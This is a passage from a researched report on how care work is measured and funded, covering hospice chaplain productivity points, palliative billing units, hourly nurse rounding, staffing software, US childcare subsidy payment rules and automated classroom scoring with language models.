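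The harder objection is that the money might do more good elsewhere. Harrison and her colleagues argue for training, staff retention and care that suits each resident. These might help more than ten extra minutes would in a home that already provides 215 minutes of care per resident per day, but probably not in a home that provides 150, where residents may be waiting for someone to come.

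## Productivity scores for hospice staff and hospital nurses

Australia averages care minutes across a whole nursing home, so a slow afternoon with one resident does not count against any particular worker. Some American hospices score each worker. These scores rarely change what an insurer pays, but they can affect whether a worker keeps her job. In hospitals, similar records help determine how many nurses work on a ward and how the hospital answers a family's complaint.

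### A chaplain's points

Allina Health, a Minneapolis health system, employs hospice chaplains to visit dying patients and support their families. In August 2022 the New York Times reported that Allina scored their work in "productivity points". A visit to a dying patient earned as little as one point, taking part in a funeral earned one and three-quarters, and a phone call to grieving relatives earned a quarter.

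*UnitedHealth Group, Allina Health criticized for digital employee monitoring practices*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, summarises the newspaper's account. Allina tightened its monitoring in August 2020. Each morning the chaplains had to enter an estimate of the day's points in a spreadsheet. At the end of the day, Allina compared the estimate with a score computed by software. Staff said their job security depended on the points.

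Chaplains said they changed which patients they saw, how long they stayed and which facilities they went to. One described doing "spiritual care drive-bys". If a patient was asleep, the chaplain could ask the nurse about any concerns, and that counted as a visit "because I laid eyes."

The arithmetic makes this easy to understand. Suppose every visit earns one point, and the contacts take the following times, including travel (the times are invented):

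| Contact | Time | Points | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long visit to a frightened patient | 2 hours | 1 | 0.5 |
| Funeral | 3 hours | 1.75 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary visit | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| Call to a relative | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 1 |
| Looking in on a sleeping patient, in a building the chaplain is already visiting | 10 minutes | 1 | 6 |

A chaplain who makes four ordinary visits, one long visit and four calls works for seven hours and earns six points. If her target is seven, she can reach it in the same time by replacing the long visit with two ordinary visits. She can also reach it by keeping the long visit and spending ten minutes beside a sleeping patient.

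Better weights would help only a little. A chaplain has no reason to prefer one contact to another only if

points for a contact = k × time the contact takes,

with the same k for every contact. Fixed points for each type of contact cannot meet this condition, because two visits of the same type can last ten minutes or two hours. If Allina awarded points for actual time, the score would become a timesheet, and chaplains would have the English care workers' reason to linger.

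A chaplain makes the morning estimate before she knows who will die that day. If a patient starts to die at ten o'clock and she stays until two, the gap between her estimate and her score grows because she did her job well. She can avoid such gaps by estimating low, if her managers accept that, or by leaving earlier.

### Allina's answer, and what happened later

Allina's director of hospice told the newspaper that the company was "extremely proud" of its care. The company considered the points a success because patient satisfaction and employee engagement had both improved. These improvements are weak evidence against the chaplains' account. Allina tightened the monitoring during the first year of the pandemic, when much else about hospice work was changing, and there was no comparison group. A hospice-wide average would also barely reflect the effect on the few patients who needed a chaplain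 for two hours.

The chaplains' evidence has the opposite weakness, because a few people described what they did but nobody counted the short visits before and after August 2020.

More than 60 Allina hospice nurses belong to a union that held a one-day strike in July 2026 and called a week-long one for September, according to KFGO's *Hospice care has increased in Minnesota* (2026). They wanted higher pay, a different staffing model and smaller caseloads. *Allina hospice nurses announce tentative agreement for first union contract* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they announced a tentative contract on 8 October. KFGO's account of the demands does not mention productivity points, so the dispute does not show whether Allina still scores its chaplains. It does show workers asking for a numerical limit of their own, since a caseload limit caps the patients on a nurse's list, whereas a points target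 sets a minimum for the work she must get through.

### Quotas elsewhere

Some chaplains outside Allina also have productivity targets. White, Sprik and colleagues (2025), in *Spiritual care in outpatient oncology*, held focus groups with chaplains from 13 cancer centres in the United States and Canada. Some had no quota, and others had to see between four and ten patients a day. Where supervisors audited the number of visits, chaplains tended to make up the total with unreferred visits to patients in the infusion area, where people receive chemotherapy. These visits lasted about ten minutes. The chaplains thought the quotas made it harder to form deep connections with patients.

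The study cannot show how common quotas are, because the researchers recruited only 13 chaplains, through their own professional networks. But the chaplains worked for different employers and described much the same response as the Allina chaplains, which makes both accounts more believable. Unannounced visits may also do some good, since a patient who would never ask for a chaplain might be glad of ten minutes' company. One chaplain in the study wanted more time for this kind of round.

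Chaplains' managers often want productivity figures too. Presbyterian Outlook's *Hospital chaplains stick to the heart of the job* (2019) reports that almost two-thirds of American hospitals make chaplains available, but tight budgets can put their jobs at risk. Catholic Health Association's *Would Software Have Soothed Fr. Mulcahy* describes managers who asked the national associations for productivity data to defend posts from elimination. Two Catholic associations had been working on the problem together since 2007 but had no clear answer, and the article considers a standard measure nearly impossible. A manager without data may lose the chaplain, which is worse for patients than having a chaplain who is rushed.

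Points and quotas also remain common for other hospice staff. In July 2025, members of the Alliance for Care at Home, a trade association, compared their targets in an online discussion, *Productivity* (2025). One hospice expected an average of 3.5 visits a day from nurses, three from social workers and five from aides. Another assigned points by type of visit, a method it had carried over from home health care. A nurse who averages 3.5 visits in an eight-hour day has about 2 hours 17 minutes for each, including the drive and the notes. That could be more than enough time in a city but barely enough in the countryside.

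### What Medicare counts in a hospice

Medicare pays hospices mainly a flat daily rate for each patient, so an extra visit costs a hospice money and brings in no revenue. The strongest argument for some kind of visit target is that, without one, a hospice could enrol many patients and seldom see them.

Medicare therefore checks visits separately from payment. CMS's *Hospice Care Index (HCI) Technical Report* (2022) includes indicators for gaps in nursing visits and for nursing minutes. Another measure, described in the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3645*, is the share of patients whom a registered nurse or medical social worker visited in person on at least two of their last three days. The measure's developer cites research linking such visits to fewer hospital stays and emergency visits near the end of life.

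A chaplain's visit does not count towards that last measure. If a dying man whose pain is under control asks for the chaplain, the hospice improves its figure by sending the nurse. It can send both, but a short-staffed hospice has a reason to send only the nurse.

### Billing units in palliative care

Palliative care teams treat the symptoms of serious illness and help patients decide what treatment they want, often long before the last weeks of life. American hospitals commonly measure these teams' output in work relative value units (wRVUs). Each billable service is assigned a fixed number of units, meant to reflect the clinician's effort and skill, so that payers can compare services as different as spinal surgery and a conversation with a patient.

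*Let's Shift How Palliative Care Teams are Measured and Valued*, from CAPC, an American organisation that supports these teams, compares two cases. In one, a nurse practitioner adjusts a cancer patient's pain relief and talks with him for 17 minutes about his goals. The visit takes about 35 minutes and earns 3.9 units, of which 1.5 are for the talk. Under American billing rules, a clinician can bill for the first half hour of such a talk once it has lasted 16 minutes, so talking for another 13 minutes would have earned nothing more. This is the same kind of threshold as the 23rd minute of an English home visit.

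In the other case, a 35-year-old woman with a wife and two small children is dying of breast cancer. The team's pharmacist advises on her pain relief. A social worker spends two hours recording her heartbeat and making thumbprints for the children, and the chaplain sits with her wife for 90 minutes. A nurse supports the newly qualified colleague who is looking after her, a specialist helps the family tell the children, and a psychologist talks with the ward staff over lunch. Together they work for 6¾ hours and earn no units, because insurers almost never pay separately for these professions. Allina's points system, by contrast, counted a chaplain's visit as work.

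CAPC urges the field to stop using these units to measure teams. It wants hospital leaders to see patients' stories alongside data on the whole programme, and it points to two national projects that are developing better measures. It also lists benefits that never appear on a bill, such as fewer admissions and shorter stays, and asks how to count the money they save.

If a hospital judged a palliative team by the admissions it prevented, the team would score best when patients chose less treatment. Many patients do choose less once someone explains the options. But the team is supposed to find out what the patient wants, and a target for avoided admissions would give it a reason to prefer that the patient choose less.

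Hospital managers have kept asking for a productivity benchmark, and CAPC's later article *Productivity Benchmarking in Palliative Care* suggests a starting point of 2,500 units a year for each clinician who can bill. That is about 11 units a day over 225 working days, and three visits like the nurse practitioner's would earn that many in under two hours. But few days consist of such visits, and travel, family meetings and teaching earn few or no units.

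The evidence behind the figure is thin, as CAPC acknowledges:

| Source | Units per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| 2010 survey, 29 respondents | 2,400 |
| 2021 industry report | about 2,100 |
| CAPC's informal enquiries, 25 programmes | 2,300 |
| One programme's own benchmark, 2022 | 4,250 |
| CAPC's suggested starting point | 2,500 |

The suggested figure is higher than all three averages. A programme at CAPC's own average of 2,300 would fall 8% short and might have to explain why. If programmes respond by billing more, the next survey will show a higher average, and the next benchmark may rise with it. Some of that increase could be accurate, because many palliative clinicians underbill for complex work. CAPC presents the figure as a basis for discussion, but a manager with no other figure is likely to use it as a target.

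### Scores that set pay, and scores that do not

Some clinicians' contracts include unit targets, so a benchmark can affect their salaries. The chaplain and social worker on the same team earn no units, so the benchmark mainly affects whether the hospital keeps their posts.

Becker's also reports an employee's account that the insurer UnitedHealth Group tracked the keystrokes of social workers and therapists. When they stopped typing, the software marked them "idle" and then "derelict", even if they were talking to a patient in person or visiting a drug treatment centre. Keyboard activity affected their pay, and the company ranked social workers on it from 1 to 5. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum confirmed that it monitored some employees, and said that no single measure could fully assess performance.

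Allina's points measured a chaplain's work poorly, but chaplains had to go near patients to earn them. A therapist's keystroke count fell when she gave a patient her full attention.

Payers neither develop nor require productivity standards, and the standards do not affect reimbursement, according to ASHA, the professional association for American speech therapists. Employers sometimes give workers the impression that insurers do require them. Each employer decides which activities count, and many count only billable time. An employer could also count family training and meetings about patients without losing insurance income, although it might need more staff to see the same number of patients.

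### Signing for hourly checks

English hospitals adopted a different kind of record, not tied to payment, after a scandal at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. Between 2005 and 2009, staff there left patients in soiled sheets and failed to help them eat or drink. In January 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, announced that nurses should check on every patient hourly. The method, called intentional rounding, came from the United States, where hospitals introduced it mainly to raise the patient experience scores on which some of their funding depended.

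Sims, Leamy and colleagues (2020), in *The delivery of compassionate nursing care in a tick-box culture*, describe a typical round. The nurse opens with a set phrase, then checks the patient's position, pain, personal needs such as the toilet, and whether water and other belongings are within reach. She asks whether there is anything else she can do, tells the patient when she will be back, and signs the chart. The script is meant to make courtesy part of the work that managers can check.

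A nurse who checked on eight patients every hour would make 96 checks in a twelve-hour shift. At three minutes each, they would take 4 hours 48 minutes, or 40% of the shift. Hospitals provided no extra time for the checks, so nurses fitted them into their other work.

Harris, Sims and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional rounding in hospital wards to improve regular interaction and engagement*, carried out the national evaluation. Of the 108 hospital trusts that answered their survey, 105 had introduced rounding in some form. The researchers then studied six wards in three trusts, where they watched care for 188 hours, observed 240 rounds, and interviewed staff, patients and relatives. From earlier research they had drawn eight ways in which rounding might work, and they looked for evidence of each:

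| How rounding might help | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nurses check the same things for everyone | Partial |
| Staff are accountable for care | Partial |
| Patients see nurses more often | Inconclusive |
| Nurses anticipate needs | Inconclusive |
| Staff communicate better with one another | Minimal |
| Nurses have protected time for care | None |
| Nurses and patients communicate better and form relationships | None |
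| Patients have more say | None |

The researchers found no evidence that structured ward rounds produced the regular interaction between nurses and patients that the government had wanted. NIHR, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *Structured nurse ward rounds support accountability and risk management*, that most conversations took place outside the rounds, and more often than the protocol required. Only four of the 34 patients interviewed said that anyone had explained rounding to them.

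Nurses signed for 86% of the rounds that the researchers observed. That figure does not count signatures for rounds that never happened, which several staff described. One staff nurse told Sims and colleagues that co-workers filled in hourly skin checks they had not done, and said "it's just a lie". Staff were not paid for filling in the chart. They valued it mainly because it protected them if a patient or relative complained, and many repeated the rule that "if it's not documented, it's not done". Records can therefore become inaccurate even when no money is at stake, if people expect to need them to defend themselves.

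Some nurses found the chart a helpful reminder, and managers of wards with many temporary staff liked having evidence of a minimum standard. One director of nursing had shown the charts to bereaved families before a coroner's inquest and thought everyone was relieved. Such relief is justified only if the ticks are accurate, and most managers who dealt with complaints looked at the whole patient record as well.

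The evaluation cannot show how rounding affects wards with very poor care, because the researchers observed wards that hospital managers had chosen, and saw generally good care and no neglect. Since 97% of the responding trusts already used rounding, there were almost no trusts without it for comparison. The data on patient harm were also too limited to show an effect on safety. *Contextual factors and intentional rounding in acute hospitals* (Hetherton, Horgan and colleagues, 2024) is a plan for a new review of when and for whom rounding works.

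### Badges that record the nurse in the room

A hospital that doubts the accuracy of its charts can track its nurses' locations instead. *Using a Real-Time Locating System to Evaluate the Impact of Telemedicine* describes a location system that Stanford Health Care installed when it opened a new building in late 2019. Staff wear a badge that sends a signal every one to three seconds, and a sensor in each patient's room picks up the signal when the badge is in its line of sight. The system records any stay longer than five seconds.

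From these signals, researchers can calculate how often a nurse enters a room, how long she stays and how much time each patient gets in a shift. *Nursing Workflow Change in a COVID-19 Inpatient Unit* did so to find out how video equipment changed nurses' work during the pandemic. It also reports that one visit can appear as several in the raw data if the nurse turns away from the sensor.

If a nurse spends 14 minutes with a patient and turns away twice for half a minute each time, the raw log might show three visits of five, four and four minutes. A manager would think her unusually attentive from the number of visits but rushed from their length. Researchers deal with this by joining stays that are close together, but this also merges the visits of a nurse who briefly leaves to fetch a blanket. The Stanford installers did only limited checks of the log against direct observation, although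 earlier research elsewhere had found close agreement.

Badges could show that a nurse signed for a visit that never happened, which is an advantage over a paper chart, but they would not show what the nurse did in the room. If a hospital disciplined nurses for missing hourly entries, a nurse could satisfy the system with twelve six-second stays, or 72 seconds in a shift. The Stanford studies used badges for research rather than discipline, so they did not test this. The meta-analysis of electronic monitoring found more stress and no better performance on average, so a hospital would have reason to try badge checks on a few wards before using them everywhere.

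### From patient records to a staffing level

Hospitals also use records to decide how many nurses a ward needs. In outline, the software reads each patient's electronic record, including drugs, test results and notes on how much help the patient needs, and places the patient in a workload category. Each category has a number of nursing hours. Newer versions use machine learning to predict the next shift's admissions and workload from past records. The calculation is then

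nurses per shift = total nursing hours needed in the shift ÷ hours one nurse works.

On a hypothetical ward of 24 patients, ten need four hours of nursing a day, ten need six and four need nine. That makes 136 hours a day, or 68 for each twelve-hour shift if the work is spread evenly. Each shift therefore needs 5.67 nurses, which the software rounds up to a recommendation of six.

If the nurses are too busy to write up two of the sickest patients properly, the software puts those patients in the middle category. The total falls to 130 hours a day and the result to 5.42, which rounds to five. The ward loses a nurse because it was already short of time. Nurses who know this may record every need as fully as possible. Their ward then gets more staff than an equally busy one with less detailed notes, much as American nursing facilities gained by recording more diagnoses.

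The hours assigned to each category may also be wrong. If a hospital was short-staffed last year and bases them on how long nurses spent with similar patients that year, the software will use the time spent on hurried care as the standard. Badge data would make the estimate more precise but would not fix this error, because badges record the time patients received, which may be less than they needed.

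Emotional needs are especially easy for software to miss. The dying woman in CAPC's example might need few drugs and no tests, so software that relied on those could put her in a low-workload category on the day when her family and the newly qualified nurse needed the most help. An experienced nurse in charge of the ward would see at once that they needed it. The accuracy of the prediction probably matters less to patients than whether the nurse in charge may overrule the recommendation and whether the hospital then finds her another nurse. A hospital could test this by letting some wards follow the software and others the nurse in charge, then comparing falls, missed care and overtime.

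## Childcare: paying for attendance and scoring interactions

American governments pay for much childcare based on attendance, and they judge some of it by scoring how adults talk to children. Attendance records resemble the visit logs used in home care. Interaction scores are meant to capture what those records leave out, such as warmth, attention and conversation, and researchers have begun training software to produce the scores.

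### A month with a stomach bug

Most federal money for childcare reaches low-income working families through the Child Care and Development Fund. The fund had $12.4 billion in fiscal year 2026 and subsidised care for more than 1.6 million children a month in 2023, mostly through vouchers that parents take to a provider of their choice (Federal Register, 2026). States run the programme and decide how to pay providers. First Five Years Fund's *Enrollment and Attendance Payment Models* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, distinguishes enrolment payment, a set amount for holding a child's place, from attendance payment, which depends on how many days the child came.

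A hypothetical home provider looks after six subsidised children at $40 a day each. The state has approved each child for 20 days in a four-week month, so she receives $4,800 for a month of full attendance. Rent, food, insurance and a part-time assistant cost her $2,800 whether or not anyone is ill, and she lives on the rest. One month, a stomach bug goes round and the children miss 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 days.

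| How the state pays | Payment | Left for her |
|---|---|---|
| By enrolment | $4,800 | $2,000 |
| In full for each child absent five days or fewer | $4,240 | $1,440 |
| In full for each child who attends at least 85% of the time | $4,040 | $1,240 |
| Only for days attended | $3,840 | $1,040 |

The two middle rows are based on the assumption that the state pays only for the days attended once a child has missed too many. The children missed a fifth of their days, and the provider loses nearly half her income under the strictest method.

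Under the five-day rule, a child's fifth absence costs the provider nothing, but the sixth costs her $240, because the state stops paying for the first five as well. She therefore has a good reason to suggest that a sick child return before the sixth absence, when the child may still be infectious. Nobody seems to have studied how often providers do this.

Some states apply the attendance threshold to the whole centre. Michigan Public's *A Biden-era rule sought to stabilize child care* (2026), an NPR report, describes Michelle Wright, who runs two centres in south-western Illinois where about 90% of families receive subsidies. If overall attendance falls below 70% in a month, she may lose some of the income she expected. When six children are out, she sends home a teacher who may have paid for a bus or an Uber to get there. The teacher loses pay because children are ill, much as an English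 home care worker does when a client goes into hospital.

### Two rules in two years

Since 2014, federal law has required states to separate payment from a child's occasional absences as far as practicable. Regulations from 2016 let states do this by paying based on enrolment, using the 85% rule, using the five-day rule, or justifying another method in the state's plan.

In March 2024 the Biden administration removed most of that choice by requiring states to pay by enrolment and in advance, as families who pay for themselves usually do. By 2026, 55 of the 56 states and territories had obtained waivers because they needed more time to meet at least one of the new requirements, and 19 had asked for two more years.

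Late in December 2025, a YouTuber alleged widespread fraud at childcare centres in Minnesota. The Trump administration tried to freeze childcare subsidies in five Democratic-led states, but a lawsuit blocked the freeze. On 5 January 2026, the administration also proposed to repeal the 2024 requirements. The federal health department (HHS, 2026) said in its announcement that these requirements let states pay "without counting attendance". Its deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, said that paying in advance on "paper enrollment" invited abuse, and pointed to Minnesota.

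The department published the final rule in May, and it took effect on 13 July 2026. It restored the four options from 2016. States may still pay by enrolment, and 29 state and territorial agencies were doing so in March.

HHS's formal proposal, *Restoring Flexibility in the Child Care and Development Fund (CCDF)* (2026), relied mainly on arguments about cost and flexibility and hardly mentioned fraud. The final rule made fraud one of its main reasons, citing states' own worries about improper payments and noting that the fund had grown by about half since 2019.

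### Would attendance payment have stopped the fraud?

Minnesota is a poor example for the government's argument. First Five Years Fund lists it among the states that paid by attendance under their 2025 plans, so enrolment payment did not cause any fraud there. An owner who bills for children who never come can also write their names on a sign-in sheet. Attendance payment protects better against an owner who keeps billing for a child whose family has left, but a state could check for this without paying by attendance, since states that pay by enrolment still require attendance records.

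The extent of the fraud is unclear. NPR reports that prosecutions are rare and that the payment error rate was below 4% in 2023. That rate is only a rough guide to fraud, because it can include honest mistakes and reviewers can miss well-hidden fraud.

Minnesota's method also shows that a state labelled as paying for "attendance" may pay for absences. According to the *Electronic Attendance and Enrollment Folder*, guidance from Minnesota's Department of Children, Youth, and Families, the state pays for up to 25 absent days per child a year, with no more than ten in a row, if the provider also charges other families for such days. In the invented month, Minnesota would pay the full $4,800, as an enrolment state would, as long as the children had absent days left.

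A yearly allowance for absences is harder on some children than on others. NAEYC's *What Does the 2026 CCDF Final Rule Change?* (2026), from the main American association for early childhood educators, points out that children in foster care may miss twice as many days as their peers because of court hearings, therapy and changes of placement. At $40 a day, a Minnesota provider would receive $440 less for a foster child who missed 36 days than for a child who missed 25. That difference could influence a provider choosing between two applicants for one place.

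Minnesota responded to the allegations by changing how it collects attendance records. On 22 June 2026 it began requiring electronic records from 75 licensed centres, and it plans to extend this to every provider that receives the subsidy. The adult who drops off or collects a child enters the time at a kiosk on a phone, tablet or computer, or in commercial software that sends the data to the state at least daily. Minnesota DCYF told state senators in *DCYF Updates* (2026) that the system would flag abnormalities and cross-check records. The system is separate from the state's software review of Medicaid claims.

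Attendance records are harder to invent when parents sign in than when the owner fills in the sheet alone, but parent sign-in raises the same problem with manual edits as in home care. A centre may correct records only if corrections are infrequent across the whole business, and each correction must show who made it and when. The guidance sets no limit on the number, so a centre whose parents often forget to sign in may come under the same suspicion as a home care agency with poor phone signal.

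Forgetting to clock in can also cost the family money. KRPS's *state child care subsidies to be distributed based on enrollment in advance* (2025) reports that under Missouri's system, parents who don't clock in have to pay for the hours themselves. The state has no record of those hours, even though the child was there and was looked after.

Minnesota pays for the whole scheduled day if a child attends part of it. A provider who sends a feverish child home at ten o'clock therefore loses nothing, while one who turns the child away at the door uses up one of the 25 days. The rule sensibly protects the provider's income, but it makes admitting a sick child slightly more attractive than refusing her.

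### Providers' objections, and what is known about supply

Most of the unique public comments on the proposal opposed it, while most state agencies that commented supported it. Providers' main complaint is that their costs do not fall when children stay at home. A centre director in West Virginia said in The 74's *Proposed Changes to Provider Pay Could Lead to Child Care Rate Hikes* that the mortgage "doesn't cost less because two kids in the classroom have the flu". A director in Louisiana said in Sullivan's *Federal Childcare Changes May Leave Providers, Families in the Lurch* that many centres paid by attendance would not survive the winter.

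The larger worry is that providers will stop accepting subsidised children, since families who pay privately bring in more money and are easier to budget for. The department acknowledged in its proposal that uncertainty about absences had led some providers to opt out, citing a 2019 report by its inspector general and a 2023 study by Slicker and colleagues that used nationally representative data. It responded in the final rule that states could still pay by enrolment.

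There is little direct evidence on how paying by enrolment affects the supply of childcare. Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care Payments* examined Massachusetts and two California counties, Los Angeles and San Bernardino, which all moved to enrolment payment in 2020. In Massachusetts, 82% of the providers that took subsidies in January and February also took them in July and August. The two counties kept 95% of their subsidised capacity. These figures are encouraging for the middle of a pandemic, but the group campaigns for childcare, and without a comparison to similar places that kept paying by attendance, it is hard to tell how much the change contributed.

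The department estimated that paying by enrolment would cost $16.5 million a year, about 0.13% of the fund. If half of the 1.6 million subsidised children live in states that pay by attendance, that is about $21 per child per year, probably less than the price of one day's care. Either those states already pay for nearly all absences, as Minnesota does, or the estimate is far too low. States' behaviour suggests that it is too low. The department says states found the 2024 requirements more expensive than it had predicted, and a Missouri advocate who supports enrolment payment told NPR that "it is expensive for states".

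Some states have already pulled back from enrolment payment. Missouri paused its plans in December 2025, Ohio postponed the change to 2028, and Washington removed the funding from its budget. Maine and West Virginia, however, wrote enrolment payment into law.

### What a CLASS observer scores

Neither payment method takes any account of what happens to a child between drop-off and collection. The best-known attempt to measure that is the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which Robert Pianta, Karen La Paro and Bridget Hamre developed at the University of Virginia. A trained observer watches a preschool classroom for about twenty minutes and then takes about ten to score ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. The observer usually repeats this several times in a morning and averages the results. The ten scores form three groups:

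| Domain | What the observer looks for | Head Start's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Warmth, absence of hostility, sensitivity to children's needs, interest in their ideas | 5 |
| Classroom organisation | Clear expectations, little wasted time, activities that hold attention | 5 |
| Instructional support | Questions that make children think, useful feedback, rich language | 2.5 |

When a child's tower of blocks falls over, one adult might say "never mind" and help to rebuild it. Another might ask what made it fall, wait for an answer, and supply the word "wobbly". Both may score well for warmth, but only the second adds much to the instructional support score, and most classrooms do badly on that. Head Start, the federal preschool programme for children from poor families, has averaged about 6 on emotional support and a little under 3 on instructional support.

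Of the measures covered so far that affect funding, CLASS comes closest to measuring relational care. An observer can distinguish a teacher who notices a frightened child from one who does not. But the scores describe the whole classroom, so everyone may overlook a quiet child all morning in a room that scores 6. The scores also cannot show whether the teacher knows that a child's father has just moved out.

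### How a score affects a grant

Head Start pays organisations through five-year grants. Since 2011, an organisation with poor results, such as low CLASS scores, has had to compete with other applicants for its next grant instead of renewing it automatically. Under the original rule, an organisation also had to compete if it scored in the lowest tenth nationally on any of the three domains, even if it scored above 5 for emotional support. A 2020 rule dropped the lowest-tenth test and set the fixed cut-offs in the table. The cut-off for instructional support started at 2.3 and was to rise to 2.5 in August 2025.

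The result for an organisation close to the threshold depends heavily on the observer. Suppose reviewers observe ten classrooms twice each and score the three aspects of instructional support every time, which makes 60 scores. If the scores add up to 150, the average is 2.5 and the organisation keeps its automatic renewal. With one point less, the average is 2.48 and it has to compete. Observers qualify by scoring within one point of an expert on at least 80% of items, so a disagreement that the training treats as acceptable could decide the outcome.

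Competing doesn't necessarily mean losing the grant. It does mean months of uncertainty for the staff, in a field where many leave anyway.

### Do ratings improve care?

Many states also publish ratings of childcare providers, often in stars, that affect funding. Louisiana bases its ratings of publicly funded programmes mainly on CLASS and links tax credits to the ratings. Texas pays providers more per subsidised child if they earn more stars, and a 2021 law, HB 2607, brought all subsidised providers into its rating scheme.

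If a state with a fixed budget pays 9% more per child for higher-quality care, it can pay for about 8% fewer children. Huff (2026), in *Texas’ child care quality control measures played a role in enrollment cuts*, reports that the Texas law, together with rising costs, a loss of federal funds and no extra state money, has forced the state to subsidise fewer children. Whether the higher payments are worth it depends on how much the care improves and what happens to the children who lose their places.

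The strongest test of whether ratings improve care comes from North Carolina, where a centre's rating under a five-star scheme affects its reputation and subsidy rate. *The Effects of Accountability Incentives in Early Childhood Education* (Bassok, Dee and Latham, 2019) compared centres just above and just below a cut-off score. This is a regression discontinuity design, like that of the hip fracture study, which compared patients admitted before and after a date.

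There is good evidence that ratings change what centres do. Centres that just missed the higher rating improved more afterwards than those that just reached it, including on an observer's rating of their classrooms. They also lost enrolment, perhaps because parents notice the stars or because something else about a lower rating makes places harder to fill.

The evidence on what children gain from it is less clear, partly because the researchers did not measure children's learning. North Carolina's observers used the Environment Rating Scale, which covers space, furniture, daily routines and activities as well as interaction, so the study does not show that CLASS incentives would work equally well. The scheme also rewards the score that improved, and a centre can raise that score by treating children better, buying equipment, or preparing carefully for the day of the visit. The fall in enrolment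 could also have contributed to the improvement, because a room with fewer children is easier to run well.

### How weakly scores predict learning

Sabol, Soliday Hong and colleagues (2013), in *Can Rating Pre-K Programs Predict Children's Learning?*, found that the overall ratings states might give, which combine several indicators, predicted learning poorly. Of these indicators, observed interaction was the best single predictor. But Perlman, Falenchuk and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of CLASS and child outcomes and found few clear associations, all of them small.

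The correlation between a CLASS score and children's gains is about 0.1, at a generous estimate. The score would then account for 1% of the differences in children's gains. If one classroom scored a standard deviation above another, its average child would end the year about a tenth of a standard deviation ahead, or at the 54th percentile instead of the 50th.

One reason for the low figure is that a few hours of observation give a noisy picture of a year. The usual correction is

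true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √reliability,

where reliability is the agreement between two observers of the same session. With an agreement of 0.55, the correlation rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. Better measurement would therefore help a little. Most of what children learn still depends on their families, their health and other things that nobody scores in a classroom.

These studies evaluate CLASS using tests of language, mathematics and social skills. But kindness also matters at the time to a three-year-old who spends nine hours a day in a centre, even if it doesn't affect test results at age five. On that view, emotional support scores are worth having for their own sake. A funder that sets a cut-off for this reason should say so, because it is hard to justify the cut-off as a way to raise school readiness if the score barely predicts it.

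A cruder measure, such as whether a teacher stays in the job, may serve relational care better. *The Effects of Financial Incentives on Teacher Turnover in Early Childhood Settings* (Bassok, Doromal and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Virginia that offered some teachers up to $1,500 if they stayed at their site for eight months. In childcare centres, turnover fell from 30% to 15%. The payment did not depend on how teachers spoke to children, so a poor teacher could earn it as easily as a good one. But children are more likely to trust an adult who stays, and eight months of work at one site is difficult to fake.

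### Software that listens to the classroom

Human observation is expensive, so most classrooms get very little of it. Software could score a recording every week. Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, describe how this can work for instructional support:

1. A speech recognition program turns a 15-minute classroom recording into text.
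2. A language model, or a simpler program that looks at which words occur, checks each thing the teacher said for 11 kinds of behaviour, such as asking an open question.
3. The system combines these judgements across the session to predict the CLASS score.

Scores from the best versions of the software correlated with human scores at 0.48, compared with up to 0.55 between two human observers. The software still did clearly worse than people on single sentences.

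The software could improve by more than the gap between 0.48 and 0.55 suggests. Both observers make errors, so if their scores correlate at 0.55, a perfect measure would correlate with either observer's scores at about √0.55, or 0.74. By the same reasoning, the software's correlation with the true score was about 0.65. The language model was Llama 2, which is now far out of date, so newer models would probably get closer. However, no model can learn from these scores to detect something that the observers consistently missed.

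Other systems add pictures and tone of voice. Ramakrishnan, Zylich and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Automated Classroom Observation*, trained a program on sound, faces and whole video frames to score positive and negative climate, two parts of emotional support. On 300 segments of toddler classroom video, its scores correlated at 0.55 and 0.63 with expert observers' scores. With sound alone, on a different and larger set of school lessons, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.41. The two sets differ too much to show what the pictures contributed, but pictures might help because much of the warmth in a toddler room is physical, such as a lap, a hand on the back, or an adult sitting on the floor.

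Human observers and a scoring program can have similar average agreement but make different kinds of error. Some observers are harsher than others, and some of that difference evens out over many visits, but a program makes the same mistake every time. If it transcribes a teacher's accent badly, or misses half of what she says because she speaks Spanish with some of the children, it will score her low every week, and more recordings will only make the wrong score look more certain.

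So far these tools are mainly used to give teachers feedback, and no Head Start or state rating decision appears to depend on an automatic score. Feedback is a much safer use because a teacher who learns that she asked two open questions all morning can decide whether that matters, and she gains nothing by fooling the software.

If an automatic score affected a centre's funding, a teacher there would have a reason to ask "why do you think that happened?" many times a day, even of a child who wanted to play alone. Human observers can be fooled too, but they would probably notice if she did not wait for the answers. A state that wanted to use automatic scores to decide funding could first run them beside human observers for a few years. It could tell only some centres how the software works and check whether the gap between the two scores grows faster in those centres.

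## Software that decides on claims and care budgets: Minnesota and Australia

Outside childcare, software already affects what governments pay for care. Minnesota uses it to flag suspicious Medicaid claims before paying them, and officials decide what to do about each one. In Australian home care, a trained assessor enters the assessment answers and an algorithm sets the client's funding.

### Minnesota's checks before payment

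In October 2025 Governor Tim Walz ordered prepayment review, which means checking a claim before paying it, for 14 Medicaid services that the state considered at high risk of fraud. They include personal care, night supervision, autism therapy and transport to medical appointments. The state had already closed one of the 14, a housing support programme, because of widespread fraud.

The contractor is Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Minnesota Reformer (2026), a news site, reports that Optum has a one-year contract worth $2.3 million to develop an "AI-enabled" review. It covers only claims that the state pays directly, and leaves out care that Medicaid clients receive through managed care insurers. A claim goes through these steps:

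1. The agency submits the claim as it always has.
2. Optum runs its tests on the claim and flags anything unusual.
3. The state releases unflagged claims for payment.
4. For a flagged claim, the state may ask the agency for documents or refer the case to its inspector general, who can investigate fraud and stop payments.

The Minnesota Department of Human Services has 30 days to pay or refuse a straightforward claim and 90 days for a complex one, such as a claim with attachments or one that replaces an earlier claim. It warned agencies that it might suspend some claims for the full 90 days.

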